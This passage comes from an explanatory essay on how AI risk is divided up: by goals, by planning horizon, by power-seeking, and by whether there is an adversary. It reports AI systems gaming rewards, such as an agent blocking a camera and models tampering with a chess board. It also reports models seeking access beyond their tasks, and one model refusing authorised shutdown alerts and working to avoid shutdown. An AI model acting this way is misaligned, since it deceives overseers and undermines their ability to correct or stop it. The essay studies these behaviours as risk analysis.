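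Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, raised a deeper problem in the comments on the 2021 essay. He thinks nobody has explained what it means for a real system to maximise expected utility. Grace appeals to preferences inside the system, but she explains these as a tendency to favour certain outcomes, which is a fact about behaviour. Ngo compares utility to the health points of characters in computer games, who die when their points reach zero. We could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that people have health points.

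Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on AI risk, replied that health points would be a great discovery if they showed doctors which casualties to treat first. Ngo agreed that they might be useful for that, but argued that an engineer who tried to build the artificial liver with the most health points would learn nothing about what healthy liver cells do. He thinks people make the same mistake when they use utility functions to reason about AI design. This is also a serious problem for dividing systems by goal-directedness, because anyone sorting systems by their goals needs to know what to look for inside them.

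Shah objected instead that Grace had assumed goals from the start. He agreed that a system that already cares about fairly simple things has a reason to pursue them consistently. But he thought the argument was weak at an earlier step, the move from being intelligent to caring about anything. He doubted, for instance, that the language model GPT-3 cared about anything.

In reply, Grace distinguished between having goals weakly (some drive towards something at least some of the time) and having them strongly (pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively). Pressure towards coherence could move a system from weak goals to strong ones. She and Shah agreed that this pressure probably doesn't exist for a system with no goals, and that nobody knows how strong it is for other systems. That seems to me an accurate summary of what the coherence arguments establish, which is much less than a proof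 that intelligent systems are dangerous.

### What counts as a goal

Ronny Fernandez defines a system as goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as pursuing a goal. This definition does not require looking inside the system. It resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting things by treating them as having beliefs and desires. We can predict a strong chess program better by asking which move helps it win than by working through its code by hand. The twitching robot is not goal-directed by this definition, because a program that prints "twitch" repeatedly is shorter than one that models the whole universe and searches for the twitches with the highest utility, and it predicts the robot just as well.

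Shah replied that this definition confuses facts about a system with facts about the observer. Some of his relatives treat their laptops as though the laptops wanted things, and without technical training, that may be their best way to predict what a laptop will do. They still shouldn't expect it to take over the world. A mouse would also meet the definition, since we predict it best by asking how it could get food. A defender of the definition can accept that and say that danger depends on how capable an optimiser the best model describes, and that the best model of a mouse describes a weak one.

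That answer works for mice but not for laptops, because it implies that a laptop has goals only until an engineer examines it. Another version from Fernandez handles laptops better. Under this version, a system has goals if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as a maximiser. This doesn't depend on what the observer knows, and depends only slightly on the choice of programming language. But to find that program for a new AI system, we would already need to know how the system behaves in unfamiliar situations, which is what we wanted the definition to help us predict.

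Ngo's own account of goals concentrates on what happens inside a system. Like Carlsmith, he separates what training selects for from what the system itself wants. Evolution gave insects instincts that sustain complicated societies, but no insect is trying to sustain one. Similarly, a program could become very good at trading shares without wanting wealth or understanding its effect on society, and gaining power without aiming at it is one of three routes to power that he describes. For a system to have goals of its own in the full sense, he looks for six abilities:

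- self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world;
- planning: it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones;
- consequentialism: it chooses between them by the value of their outcomes;
- scale: its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future;
- coherence: its parts work together on the plan it judges best;
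- flexibility: it changes the plan when circumstances change.

Each of these comes in degrees, and Ngo presents the list as a starting point. A calculator probably has none of them. A satellite navigation device has a little consequentialism, because it sends drivers around traffic jams. People have all six but often fall short on coherence, for example when they set an early alarm and then switch it off. Ngo also allows a group of AI systems to have all six collectively when no single member does, so whether a system counts as goal-directed can depend on where its boundary is drawn, as it did for the oracle and its script.

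Ngo expects a system's goals to use whatever concepts it has, and those concepts may include limits that nobody wrote down. For example, someone who wants a coffee could order ten in case nine fail to arrive. Hardly anyone does, partly because of the cost, but also because wanting a coffee normally doesn't mean wanting to maximise the probability of having one. An AI system trained on small tasks might have similarly modest goals, or it might extend them, as humans did. We evolved in small groups, and some of us now try to change the whole world.

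The risk from a system depends on its goals as well as on how strongly it pursues them. Ngo notes that a system could score highly on all six abilities and have the goal of remaining subordinate to humans, in which case it might never try to gain influence. The goal-directed category can therefore include safe systems as well as dangerous ones.

### How much goal-directedness is dangerous

The Misspecified Goal argument is most convincing for a system that maximises utility. In her 2022 essay, Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes could satisfy both, but if energy is scarce, each has a reason to take it from the other. A maximiser with almost any large goal would have the same reason to take resources from us, because it could use anything we use.

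No real system is a maximiser in this sense, because the calculations are far too large for any computer or brain. Grace calls systems that push towards an outcome without maximising anything "pseudo-agents", and puts them on a rough spectrum. A thermostat is near one end, a thermostat that also opens the windows is further along, and one that builds a mining empire to pay for research into keeping the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit is much further along. She places humans in between, perhaps not very far along, but far enough to be alarming.

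She also describes a household robot made entirely of reflexes. If it is in the hallway, it moves north, and if it is in the kitchen with its hands by its legs, it raises them. It could tidy a house reliably with enough of these rules. It would not discover strange new ways to tidy, and nothing would push it to become more coherent unless one of its reflexes led it to change itself. A similar system might run part of a large company, making plans and forecasting sales without considering whether to manipulate the whole population into shopping there.

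Buyers may prefer systems of this kind because they want AI to work out how to reach an objective, but not in ways that ruin them. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success by surprising means. She still expects companies to build systems with stronger goals than would be best for society, since other people will bear some of the harm. It is unclear how close this takes them to danger, because nobody has measured how strong the pressures are or how much goal-directedness a catastrophe would require.

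This makes it hard to decide where to draw the line. Drawing it at utility maximisation would class every real system as safe, including any that could disempower us, while drawing it at any tendency to bring about an outcome would class thermostats as dangerous. Nearly everything people want to classify, from chatbots to human beings, lies between these extremes.

The noughts-and-crosses example suggests a more useful dividing line: whether a system finds new routes to its outcome when someone blocks the usual one. The argument for danger requires this ability, but not perfect maximisation. If someone locks the kitchen door, the reflex robot will walk into it, while a more goal-directed robot will look for the key. A barrier may therefore be enough to prevent a disaster with the first robot, but the second may try to get past it.

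Even this line leaves many systems in between, because a system can be persistent about some obstacles and not others. A language model working as a programmer might rewrite a failing program ten times, then stop when it needs a password it doesn't have. Another might search the company's files for the password. Both were trying to finish the program, so an analyst who counts only the second as a goal-directed risk is sorting by what a system will do for its goal rather than by whether it has one.

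## Dividing by planning and time horizon

Some authors prefer to divide AI risk by planning, because a programming system that searches for a password when it gets stuck seems to have worked out what the password would let it do. People readily say that a microwave is "trying" to warm their food or a thermostat to keep the house at a certain temperature, but Carlsmith notes that they are less tempted to say that either is planning to. A plan also has to exist somewhere before it is carried out, so researchers can look for it inside the system.

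### What counts as planning

Carlsmith defines agentic planning as making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. His standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The traveller knows roughly what each choice would lead to (a flight takes hours, a bus takes days) and picks the one whose result they prefer.

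People sometimes dispute whether human minds really work this way. Carlsmith avoids the dispute by requiring only that a system come close enough to justify predicting its behaviour as if it worked this way. The system doesn't need long-term aims, an explicit formula for its objective, or to plan at all times. It could plan only when someone gives it a task. Even a system that can only answer questions could qualify, for example by planning which lines of reasoning to follow.

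He sorts some familiar cases like this:

| System | Agentic planner? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MuZero, which learns a model of a game such as chess | Yes | It uses the model to plan its moves |
| Thermostats, bottle caps, forest fires | No | They don't use a model of the world to pursue the outcomes they cause |
| AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft | Unclear | Its strategies are long and flexible, but it may not represent their long-term consequences |
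| GPT-3 | Unclear | Its text doesn't reveal whether it planned while writing |
| A system that only writes out a business plan | No | It doesn't write the plan in order to choose actions that promote its own objectives |

MuZero is a planner but no threat to anyone, because it models only games. Carlsmith therefore adds a further condition, strategic awareness, which requires a system to plan with models good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the environment. Roughly, the system could predict the results of getting more computing power, or of resisting attempts to switch it off, as reliably as a person could. AlphaGo fails this condition, and Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars do too, although he counts some of them as planners.

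The unclear cases matter most, because modern AI systems are far more like GPT-3 than a thermostat. To settle them, we have to examine how a system works internally rather than argue that a task is too hard to do without planning. Carlsmith thinks people have a poor record when they predict that AI will need the same abilities as humans to do the same task.

### Finding plans inside networks

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network's designers gave it no explicit model of the game in which to try out moves, but it might have learned to plan anyway or learned a collection of tricks that look like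 planning.

The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read the network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. In one puzzle, the network started with a route that looked promising but didn't work, then replaced it with a longer one. The predictions also became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, as we would expect if it was using the time to improve its plan.

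A probe can show that a network contains some information without showing that the network uses it. Bush and colleagues therefore built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short one. They added the pattern for "never" to its activity at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. The network then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they altered, compared with about 30% when they added random patterns of similar size. Getting it to push a box along the long route worked less often, in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

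This is good evidence that the network acts on its plans, although the levels were simple. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) notes that most simple levels don't require long-term planning, and tests its own probes on hard levels that a greedy player can't solve.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, can plan ahead even though it writes one word (or part of a word) at a time. When the researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Internal features that represent "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

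When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. The middle of the line changed too, so the planned ending influenced the words before it. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote about a meadow's "verdant green". In the carrot poem, steering the model towards a different ending worked only at the line break.

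Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed planned words in the others, or the model may not always plan. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so they describe their examples as success cases.

Later work suggests that this kind of planning is less common than it first appeared. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of language models on rhyming couplets. In all three, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But altering that activity showed that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, depended on it. The others relied on the first line's rhyme word all the way to the end of the second line.

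*What's the Plan?*, another 2026 paper, reports that steering can change the rhyme across many models, which seems to conflict with this result. The two may be compatible, because steering pushes a strong signal into a network and so shows what the network can respond to, which may differ from what it normally relies on.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) defines a model as planning for a later word if it contains an internal representation of that word and removing the representation affects whether the word appears. By this standard, most of the models that Ma and Rui tested were not planning at the line break, even though a probe could detect the rhyme there. This definition is much closer to a test that two researchers could run and agree on than anything we have for goals. So far it has worked for rhymes and box-pushing, but nobody has used it to find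 a plan to gain power.

### How far ahead a system plans

A system that plans one line of verse ahead is harmless, so some authors classify systems by how far ahead they plan. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues focus on long-term planning agents. They argue that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control, and that testing a sufficiently capable one is unlikely to reveal this.

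An agent's time horizon can affect whether testing reveals that it is dangerous. Suppose an agent would gain something by copying itself to another company's computers, but its developers will test it for a month first. If it considers only the next hour, it has no reason to wait, and the developers may catch it trying. If it considers the next year, it has a reason to behave perfectly for the month, and its test results will look the same as a safe system's.

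Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that developers not be permitted to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments tightly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting. This goes much further than the usual approach of testing a system and then deciding whether to release it, but the proposal follows if they are right that the tests won't work.

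*Position* (2025) instead proposes regulating AI agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously. Inspectors could probably count actions more easily than measure how far ahead a system plans. But a system can act autonomously for a week without planning more than a minute ahead, so a rule based on action sequences would cover different systems from a rule based on planning horizon.

### Training that looks one step ahead

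Developers could also limit how far ahead training itself looks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method of this kind; Shah, who made the case against deriving goals from coherence, is the senior author. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action that maximises

reward now + expected rewards later.

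MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the future:

reward now + overseer's approval.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not have wanted. In ordinary training, an early step that sets up a trick gets credit when the trick later earns a reward, but under MONA the step gets credit only if the overseer can see why it would help.

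One experiment used a grid of 16 squares with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The designers wanted the agent to push one box into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera saw this happen. But the agent earned 1 point for every box in the hole and lost 0.01 for every step, so it could score higher by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes in. If the intended route took 8 steps and the route that blocked the camera took 20 (invented numbers), the agent would earn 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 for the first and 2 − 0.20 = 1.80 for the second.

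The researchers varied the training horizon from 1 step to the full 50. With a horizon of 1 and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box and left the camera alone. With longer horizons, it blocked the camera more often. When they made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but they still found one at which it did so without cheating. In a separate test, they started with a neural network that always cheated, and training it with MONA stopped the cheating.

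Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA would probably never teach a system to play a move that AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, because no overseer would have approved of it. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, and they say it removes the incentive for multi-step tricks but doesn't guarantee that a system won't use them.

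A system trained with MONA can still carry out long plans. An overseer can approve the first step of a year-long plan if they understand where it leads. The method separates foresight that people can follow from foresight that comes from trial and error, and this distinction seems to me a better target than the length of the plan.

### Short plans with long effects

The same experiments show why a safe horizon is hard to choose. In one variation, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the training horizon could be before the agent learned to cheat. The safe horizon therefore depends on the length of the shortest harmful trick, which nobody knows in advance for a real system. It also depends on what counts as a step. A model that writes a whole program in one step can cheat within that step, for example by storing the expected test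 answers instead of solving the problem.

A system may not have a single planning horizon. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on a grammar task prepared mainly for the next few words, while models trained to find paths prepared much further ahead. A regulator who measured a system's horizon on one task could badly misjudge its horizon on another.

Learned habits cause a different problem, because they can have the same effects as plans. In the main camera experiment, the training method worked backwards through the possible positions and gave each one a value. When the agent runs, it looks only one step ahead, comparing the values of the positions it can reach with its next move. It still blocks the camera, because the long-range calculation was done during training. How much the agent plans therefore depends on whether we count its training or only what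 it does while running.

Carlsmith accepts that the line between reflexes and plans can blur, since all complex thinking consists of simpler steps. Under his prediction-based standard, a habit that adapted to enough new situations would probably count as a plan. This standard is reasonable, but it means that finding no explicit plan inside a system doesn't show that the system is safe.

Several short-sighted systems can also combine into a far-sighted one. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive. One system predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings, another generates plans that should score well, a third predicts whether a panel of people would consider them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides them into tasks. Together they plan how to maximise long-term earnings within the law, even though none of them needs to have that goal.

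Something similar happened by accident in another MONA experiment, in which a language model summarised loan applications. The researchers had made up the data so that an applicant's nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision, and they penalised any mention of it. In one version, approval for each summary depended on the decision a second, unchanging model made after reading it. The first model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the second model's decisions followed the tone. The pair therefore discriminated by nationality, even though training rewarded the first model for only a single step.

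A ban on long-term planners would therefore have to cover combinations of systems. Otherwise, a developer could build a system that plans only one day ahead and leaves notes for the next day's copy, and 365 copies could carry out a year-long plan. They count as a long-term planner only if we treat all the copies and their notes as one system.

Dividing systems by planning horizon would misclassify the risk of some of them even if the horizon could be measured perfectly. A program that schedules a farm's crop rotation might plan ten years ahead and pose no threat, while a system with the goal of avoiding shutdown might need to plan only for the few minutes before an engineer arrives.

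## Dividing by power-seeking

The crop program and the system that avoids shutdown differ most in how they would respond to an attempt to switch them off. The farmer can turn off the crop program at any time, even though it has planned ten years ahead, but the other system would try to stop the engineer. Some researchers therefore divide AI risk by power-seeking, which means acting to gain or keep power rather than merely coming to have it. Carlsmith, who argues for this division in detail, uses "power" to mean roughly anything that would be useful to many different agents in their surroundings, whatever they want. This usually includes money, computing power and influence over people.

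### Damage that does not fight back

Carlsmith starts with how other technologies fail. A plane crash or a nuclear meltdown can do terrible damage, but the damage is passive. Nuclear contamination spreads and is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread or to avoid the clean-up. Pathogens and computer viruses are a closer comparison because they copy themselves, but they can't predict what the people fighting them will do. A power-seeking AI system could, and it might be better at predicting its opponents' actions than those people are.

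His example is an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only town A during certain storms, which could seriously harm town B. The system would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to calculate better ways of supplying town A, or if it resisted engineers who tried to disconnect it from the grid. If it does neither, the engineers can disconnect it and end the harm.

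In general, a system that doesn't seek power can do only the harm that its existing power allows, and it won't try to keep that power when people want to take it away. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem before it became existential. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) similarly argues that a system with an unintended goal isn't necessarily a problem while people have enough power to prevent the harm it attempts.

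This reasoning works best for systems that start with little power and fail slowly. If a system already controls a country's missiles, the limit on its harm offers little reassurance, because a mistaken launch could be over before anyone could correct it. Carlsmith claims only that power-seeking is the most salient route to existential catastrophe from unintended AI behaviour, which allows for cases like this.

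He also restricts the dangerous category to power-seeking that designers did not intend. This excludes an AI system that a general orders to seize the capital. The system would gain power and fight anyone who tried to stop it, which is the behavior used to justify the division, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classifies the use of AI to gain power as misuse. The division therefore depends on whose intentions the system serves as well as on whether it seeks power.

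### Catastrophe with and without influence-seeking

*What failure looks like*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), had already described two scenarios that a similar division separates. Both describe what might happen if no one learns how to build AI systems that try to do what people want.

In one story, AI makes society much better at pursuing whatever it can measure. A police force wants less crime but can only measure reported crime, so its AI systems learn to suppress complaints and create a false sense of security. Companies increase their profits by manipulating customers. People notice that something is wrong, but human reasoning can no longer compete with these methods, and society gradually loses the ability to choose its direction without any of the systems having to seek influence.

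In the other story, some AI systems do seek influence. Training tries a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence would score well, because good scores would lead people to give it more to do. Such systems would behave well until society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack, and would then stop cooperating. For Christiano, this differs from an ordinary accident mainly because powerful influence-seeking systems would still be there afterwards, and people probably could not get rid of them.

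If Carlsmith is right, the first kind of catastrophe should be much easier to correct. But in Christiano's account, people fail to correct it because millions of systems pursuing simple goals collectively oppose any large attempt. For instance, a police system that suppresses complaints would also suppress complaints about itself, even without a goal of staying in charge, because each complaint lowers its score.

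Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include misleading people and weakening human institutions. If these count, this system is seeking power too, and power-seeking no longer separates the two stories. Christiano doubts there is a clean line between a system whose measure of success has broken down completely and one that isn't pursuing the measure at all. A commenter on his post added that systems of either kind could end up controlling robot armies and using them against people.

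### Three routes to power

Ngo describes three ways in which AI systems could end up with power.

- As a means: a system hacks into other computers because it needs them to finish a calculation.
- As an end: a system that earned rewards for gathering resources during training comes to want resources for their own sake.
- Without aiming at it: people hand power to a system that never tried to get it.

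Systems count as power-seeking whether they seek power as a means to another goal or as an end in itself, and Ngo calls both influence-seeking. Most of the debate has concerned power as a means. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives the example of a person who wants only to survive. If others might attack, and nobody can be relied on to retaliate against them, it makes sense for that person to seek power.

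An AI system that is given power without seeking it counts as the supposedly safer kind, but people can give it a lot of power. For example, a furniture company lets an AI system set its prices. The prices are good, so the company lets the system choose suppliers and then decide whom to hire. The managers retire without training successors, and after ten years nobody else knows how to run the business. The system never asked for any of this power. The harm it could do is still limited by the power it has, but that is now all of the company's power. The directors can switch it off at any time, but the company would probably collapse.

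This could happen to a whole society, in what researchers call gradual disempowerment. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI workers. Together, the workers would be much more powerful than humans and could stop humans from reversing the change. In that case the systems would gain power without seeking it and might then act to keep it, so the division would put the start and end of the same catastrophe in different categories.

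The company is also a problem for the boundary test. The AI system on its own seeks nothing, but the company may be trying hard to grow, and Christiano includes companies obsessed with growth among his influence-seeking patterns. So whether this counts as power-seeking depends on whether we look at the software or the business around it.

### The goals inside "seeking"

We can't tell whether a system is seeking power without knowing something about what it is trying to do, because seeking power means acting in order to gain or keep it, which is itself a goal. This undermines the hope that power-seeking would give a clearer dividing line than goal-directedness. Carlsmith has the same difficulty, because his dangerous category covers power-seeking that comes from problems with a system's objectives. He admits that he has no rigorous way to tell whether behaviour comes from those problems or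 from other faults, and doubts that the distinction will always be deep.

The objection is less damaging than it looks, because we can recognise one aim without knowing all the others. If a man changes the locks on a shared flat, we can tell that he wants to keep someone out, even if we don't know why. Engineers might also be able to tell that a system is trying to stay switched on without knowing its overall goal.

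Carlsmith also sketches a version of the argument that relies on how a system's behaviour carries over to new situations, rather than on its goals. Suppose a system brings about a certain outcome in a wide range of complex situations, and we expect it to do the same in a new one. If gaining power would bring about the outcome there, we should expect the system to gain power. He thinks the argument is strongest when it relies on planning, though. It could also fail if developers trained the system to bring about the outcome only in ways that don't involve gaining power.

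### Defining it by behaviour

We could try to remove goals from the definition by counting a system as power-seeking if it gains or keeps more access than anyone authorised.

A user might ask an assistant to get more computing power for a project. If the assistant fills in the company's request form and receives ten machines, it has acted to gain power, but with permission. If it uses a colleague's password to take the machines, it has exceeded its authority. The behavioural definition separates these cases well, and investigators could apply it using the computer logs.

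It also includes some mistakes. If a misplaced zero in the assistant's order brings it 100 machines instead of ten, it has more machines than anyone authorised, even though it didn't seek them. And it leaves out power that a system gains by permission, however it gets that permission. An assistant could persuade its manager to approve a thousand machines, then ten thousand, then unrestricted access, without ever breaking a rule. The furniture company would also be left out, because the directors approved every step.

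*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found no public examples of misaligned power-seeking in AI systems. Researchers have since built tests for it. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they often measure it by whether a model evades human control or wins by illegitimate means. In one of the paper's examples, models playing chess against a much stronger program sometimes altered the board, which is clearly cheating but gave them no power outside the game.

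*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) uses a more careful version of the behavioural definition. It counts attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the assigned task requires. The study had seven models manage a Linux computer and gave them 2,800 tasks in total, such as creating a user account that can only read log files. A model that also gave itself unrestricted access to the computer would count as seeking power.

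An AI judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them, or 1.4% of all tasks. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 5.6%. Azarm and colleagues read only a sample of the tasks the judge didn't flag, but found no missed cases.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, often finishing a task and starting the next one before anyone told it to. Azarm and colleagues concluded that some of this was confusion, and that separating out such errors would have lowered the model's score. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes went back to fix tasks it had failed, mostly when the researchers had warned that it would be shut down if its pass rate fell below 70%. The researchers classed this as self-preservation, although it would seem sensible for an employee to work harder after such a warning.

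Azarm and colleagues also sent the models an alert that told them to abandon their task and included a code they had been given in advance. Opus rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts because it took them for attempts to trick it. Azarm and colleagues recorded the refusals under "resistance to goal modification" and left them out of the power-seeking rate, even though their definition of power-seeking includes resisting oversight. Including them would probably have made Opus's rate much higher.

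The label doesn't change what the models did. Choosing one depends on what we think the model was doing when it refused, and we have to make the same judgement to apply the word "attempts" in the definition. The judge also read the reasons the models wrote down, partly to distinguish misunderstandings from power-seeking. Behaviour is good evidence of power-seeking, but people still have to interpret it.

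### Defining it by outcome

We could instead ignore both aims and permissions, and ask only whether a system ends up with power that people can't easily take back. This test covers the furniture company and much of the software that already runs banks and hospitals, which people couldn't switch off tomorrow without serious harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system of limited ability can have major consequences if it is widely deployed or has a critical role.

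An outcome definition leaves out failed attempts. If an assistant tries to copy itself to an outside server and an engineer stops it, the assistant has gained nothing, but developers would still want to record the attempt as a warning. The table applies each definition to these cases.

| Case | Acts in order to gain or keep power | Exceeds its authority | Ends up with power that is hard to take back |
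| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant gets ten machines through the request form | Yes | No | No |
| Assistant gets 100 machines because of a misplaced zero | Not the extra 90 | Yes | No |
| Assistant tries to copy itself and an engineer stops it | Yes | Only if attempts count | No |
| Company hands its decisions to an AI system | No | No | Yes |

No two columns agree on every case, so replacing one definition with another changes which risks count as power-seeking. The outcome definition is the only one that includes the company, but it doesn't separate out the systems that would resist losing what they had, which was the original reason for the division.

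### How much power, and what kind

Even if we could always tell what a system was seeking, we would need to know how much power it stood to gain. Alexander Turner and colleagues have a formal definition, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out. Simplified, it measures the power of a position by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

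power of a position = sum over goals of (weight of the goal × best result the agent could achieve).

Here is how this might work for an agent that could have either a factory or a television station, with made-up chances of success.

| Goal | With the factory | With the television station |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make a million chairs | 80% | 10% |
| Win an election | 10% | 70% |
| Cure a disease | 30% | 20% |
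| Average, equal weights | 40% | 33% |
| Average, election weighted at half | 32.5% | 42.5% |

The factory gives more power if the goals have equal weight, but the television station gives more if the election counts for half and the other goals for a quarter each. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes more generally that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about its final goals. We would therefore need to know something about goals even to measure the power a system is seeking.

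The weights stop mattering at the extreme, because an agent that could have both the factory and the station would do at least as well on every goal as an agent with only one. Tarsney likewise finds that the idea of power as a generally useful goal predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The concept of power is clearest for the takeovers that worry people most, and much less clear for the small steps that might lead to them.

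Nearly every useful action gains a little power in this sense. A cleaning robot that returns to its charger will be able to do more tomorrow, and so will an assistant that saves a copy of its work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* defines power-seeking as a tendency to preserve options and acquire resources that help achieve goals, which would include both of these actions. As Thorstad observes, an agent could seek this kind of power to benefit humanity or save the whales.

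The useful distinction must therefore be one of degree. Thorstad contrasts wanting a monthly salary, which almost everyone does, with robbing a bank, and robbing a bank with seeking permanent control over humanity, which almost nobody does. Carlsmith's argument sets a threshold of power-seeking that does over a trillion dollars of damage. That threshold measures harm already done, but developers need to recognise a dangerous system before it does such damage.

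A system that has never sought much power may still seek it later. Carlsmith notes that most people don't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. How much power someone seeks depends partly on how easy it is to get. A system might behave perfectly in a test where extra access is hard to get, then take that access when someone leaves an administrator's password in a shared file.

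A better threshold might be whether the system gives power back when the people entitled to it ask. The cleaning robot can charge its battery every night without worrying anyone, provided its owner can still switch it off. This threshold keeps the most important part of Carlsmith's argument and doesn't require adding up factories and television stations. It still needs a rule for models that refuse because they doubt who is asking. It also doesn't help the directors of the furniture company, who can have their power back but can no longer use it.

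### Capacity for influence

*Defining dangerous AI* (2025) introduces "power-intelligence", an agent's capacity to exert influence across a class of similar environments that contain other agents. An AI system that could get the outcomes it wanted in many different markets or negotiations would have high power-intelligence, whether or not it had ever tried to. The paper also examines how agents relate to one another, for example through competition or dependence. It calls an AI system dangerous if it combines high power-intelligence with relationships that might give it an incentive to harm others, and argues that this combination tells us more about existential risk than "power-seeking" does.

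Capacity has the practical advantage that developers could measure it before a system had sought any power. A system's relationship with the people it affects also matters. For example, a trading system that needs its customers has less reason to ruin them than one that competes with them for electricity.

But the second half of the definition still depends on goals, because a system's incentives depend on what it is trying to achieve. Competition for electricity gives a system an incentive to harm its rivals only if getting the electricity serves its goals, or if someone has trained it to act as though it did. The first half also has a gap. A simple program that controls the only pumps in a flooded city has enormous influence there but little ability to influence anything elsewhere, so it would presumably have low power-intelligence.

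Dividing systems by capacity alone, without the condition about incentives, would group together systems that need very different precautions. Two AI systems that manage a country's food supply might have the same capacity for influence, but if the government asked for control back, one might hand it over while the other locked officials out of the warehouses.

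## Dividing by whether something works against the safeguards

The officials locked out of the warehouses have a harder problem than officials whose software has crashed, because a system that locks people out may also block their next way in. A crash may be difficult to repair, but it won't respond to the repair. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Google DeepMind, use this difference to divide AI risk in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI) that does at least as well as 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they distinguish four areas of risk by who, if anyone, is the adversary.

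| Area | What happens | Main driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | A user tells the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary |
| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary |
| Mistakes | The AI system causes harm without realising it | The world is complex |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | Incentives, culture and so on |

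If a hacker uses AI to attack a water supply, that is misuse. If an AI system gives answers that it knows are wrong but that survive scrutiny, that is misalignment. If an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance, that is a mistake.

Shah and colleagues chose these areas because they call for different remedies. They want to counter misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from dangerous people. To counter misalignment, they borrow from computer security and treat the AI system as an insider who may be untrustworthy. They think ordinary safety engineering is enough for mistakes. Developers can test the system, keep it out of situations where a few errors could be disastrous, check its actions before they take effect, and raise the stakes gradually, as makers of self-driving cars have done. They expect severe harm from mistakes to be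 significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, and they leave mistakes out of the rest of the paper. Treating mistakes separately makes sense only if the presence of an adversary changes which remedies work.

### Why an opponent changes the arithmetic

Suppose an AI system has a fault that appears in one situation in a million. If people use the system in 1,000 situations that arise by chance, the probability that they meet the fault is

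1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000 ≈ 0.1%.

Now suppose someone searches ten million situations for ones that trigger the fault. They should find about ten, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 22,000.

A developer who runs 1,000 random tests will probably miss this fault too, but the next 1,000 users probably won't run into it either. Random testing works against accidents because the tests resemble ordinary use, so a fault too rare to show up in the tests will also be rare in use. An opponent chooses the situations, so a fault that is rare in the tests can still come up often in use.

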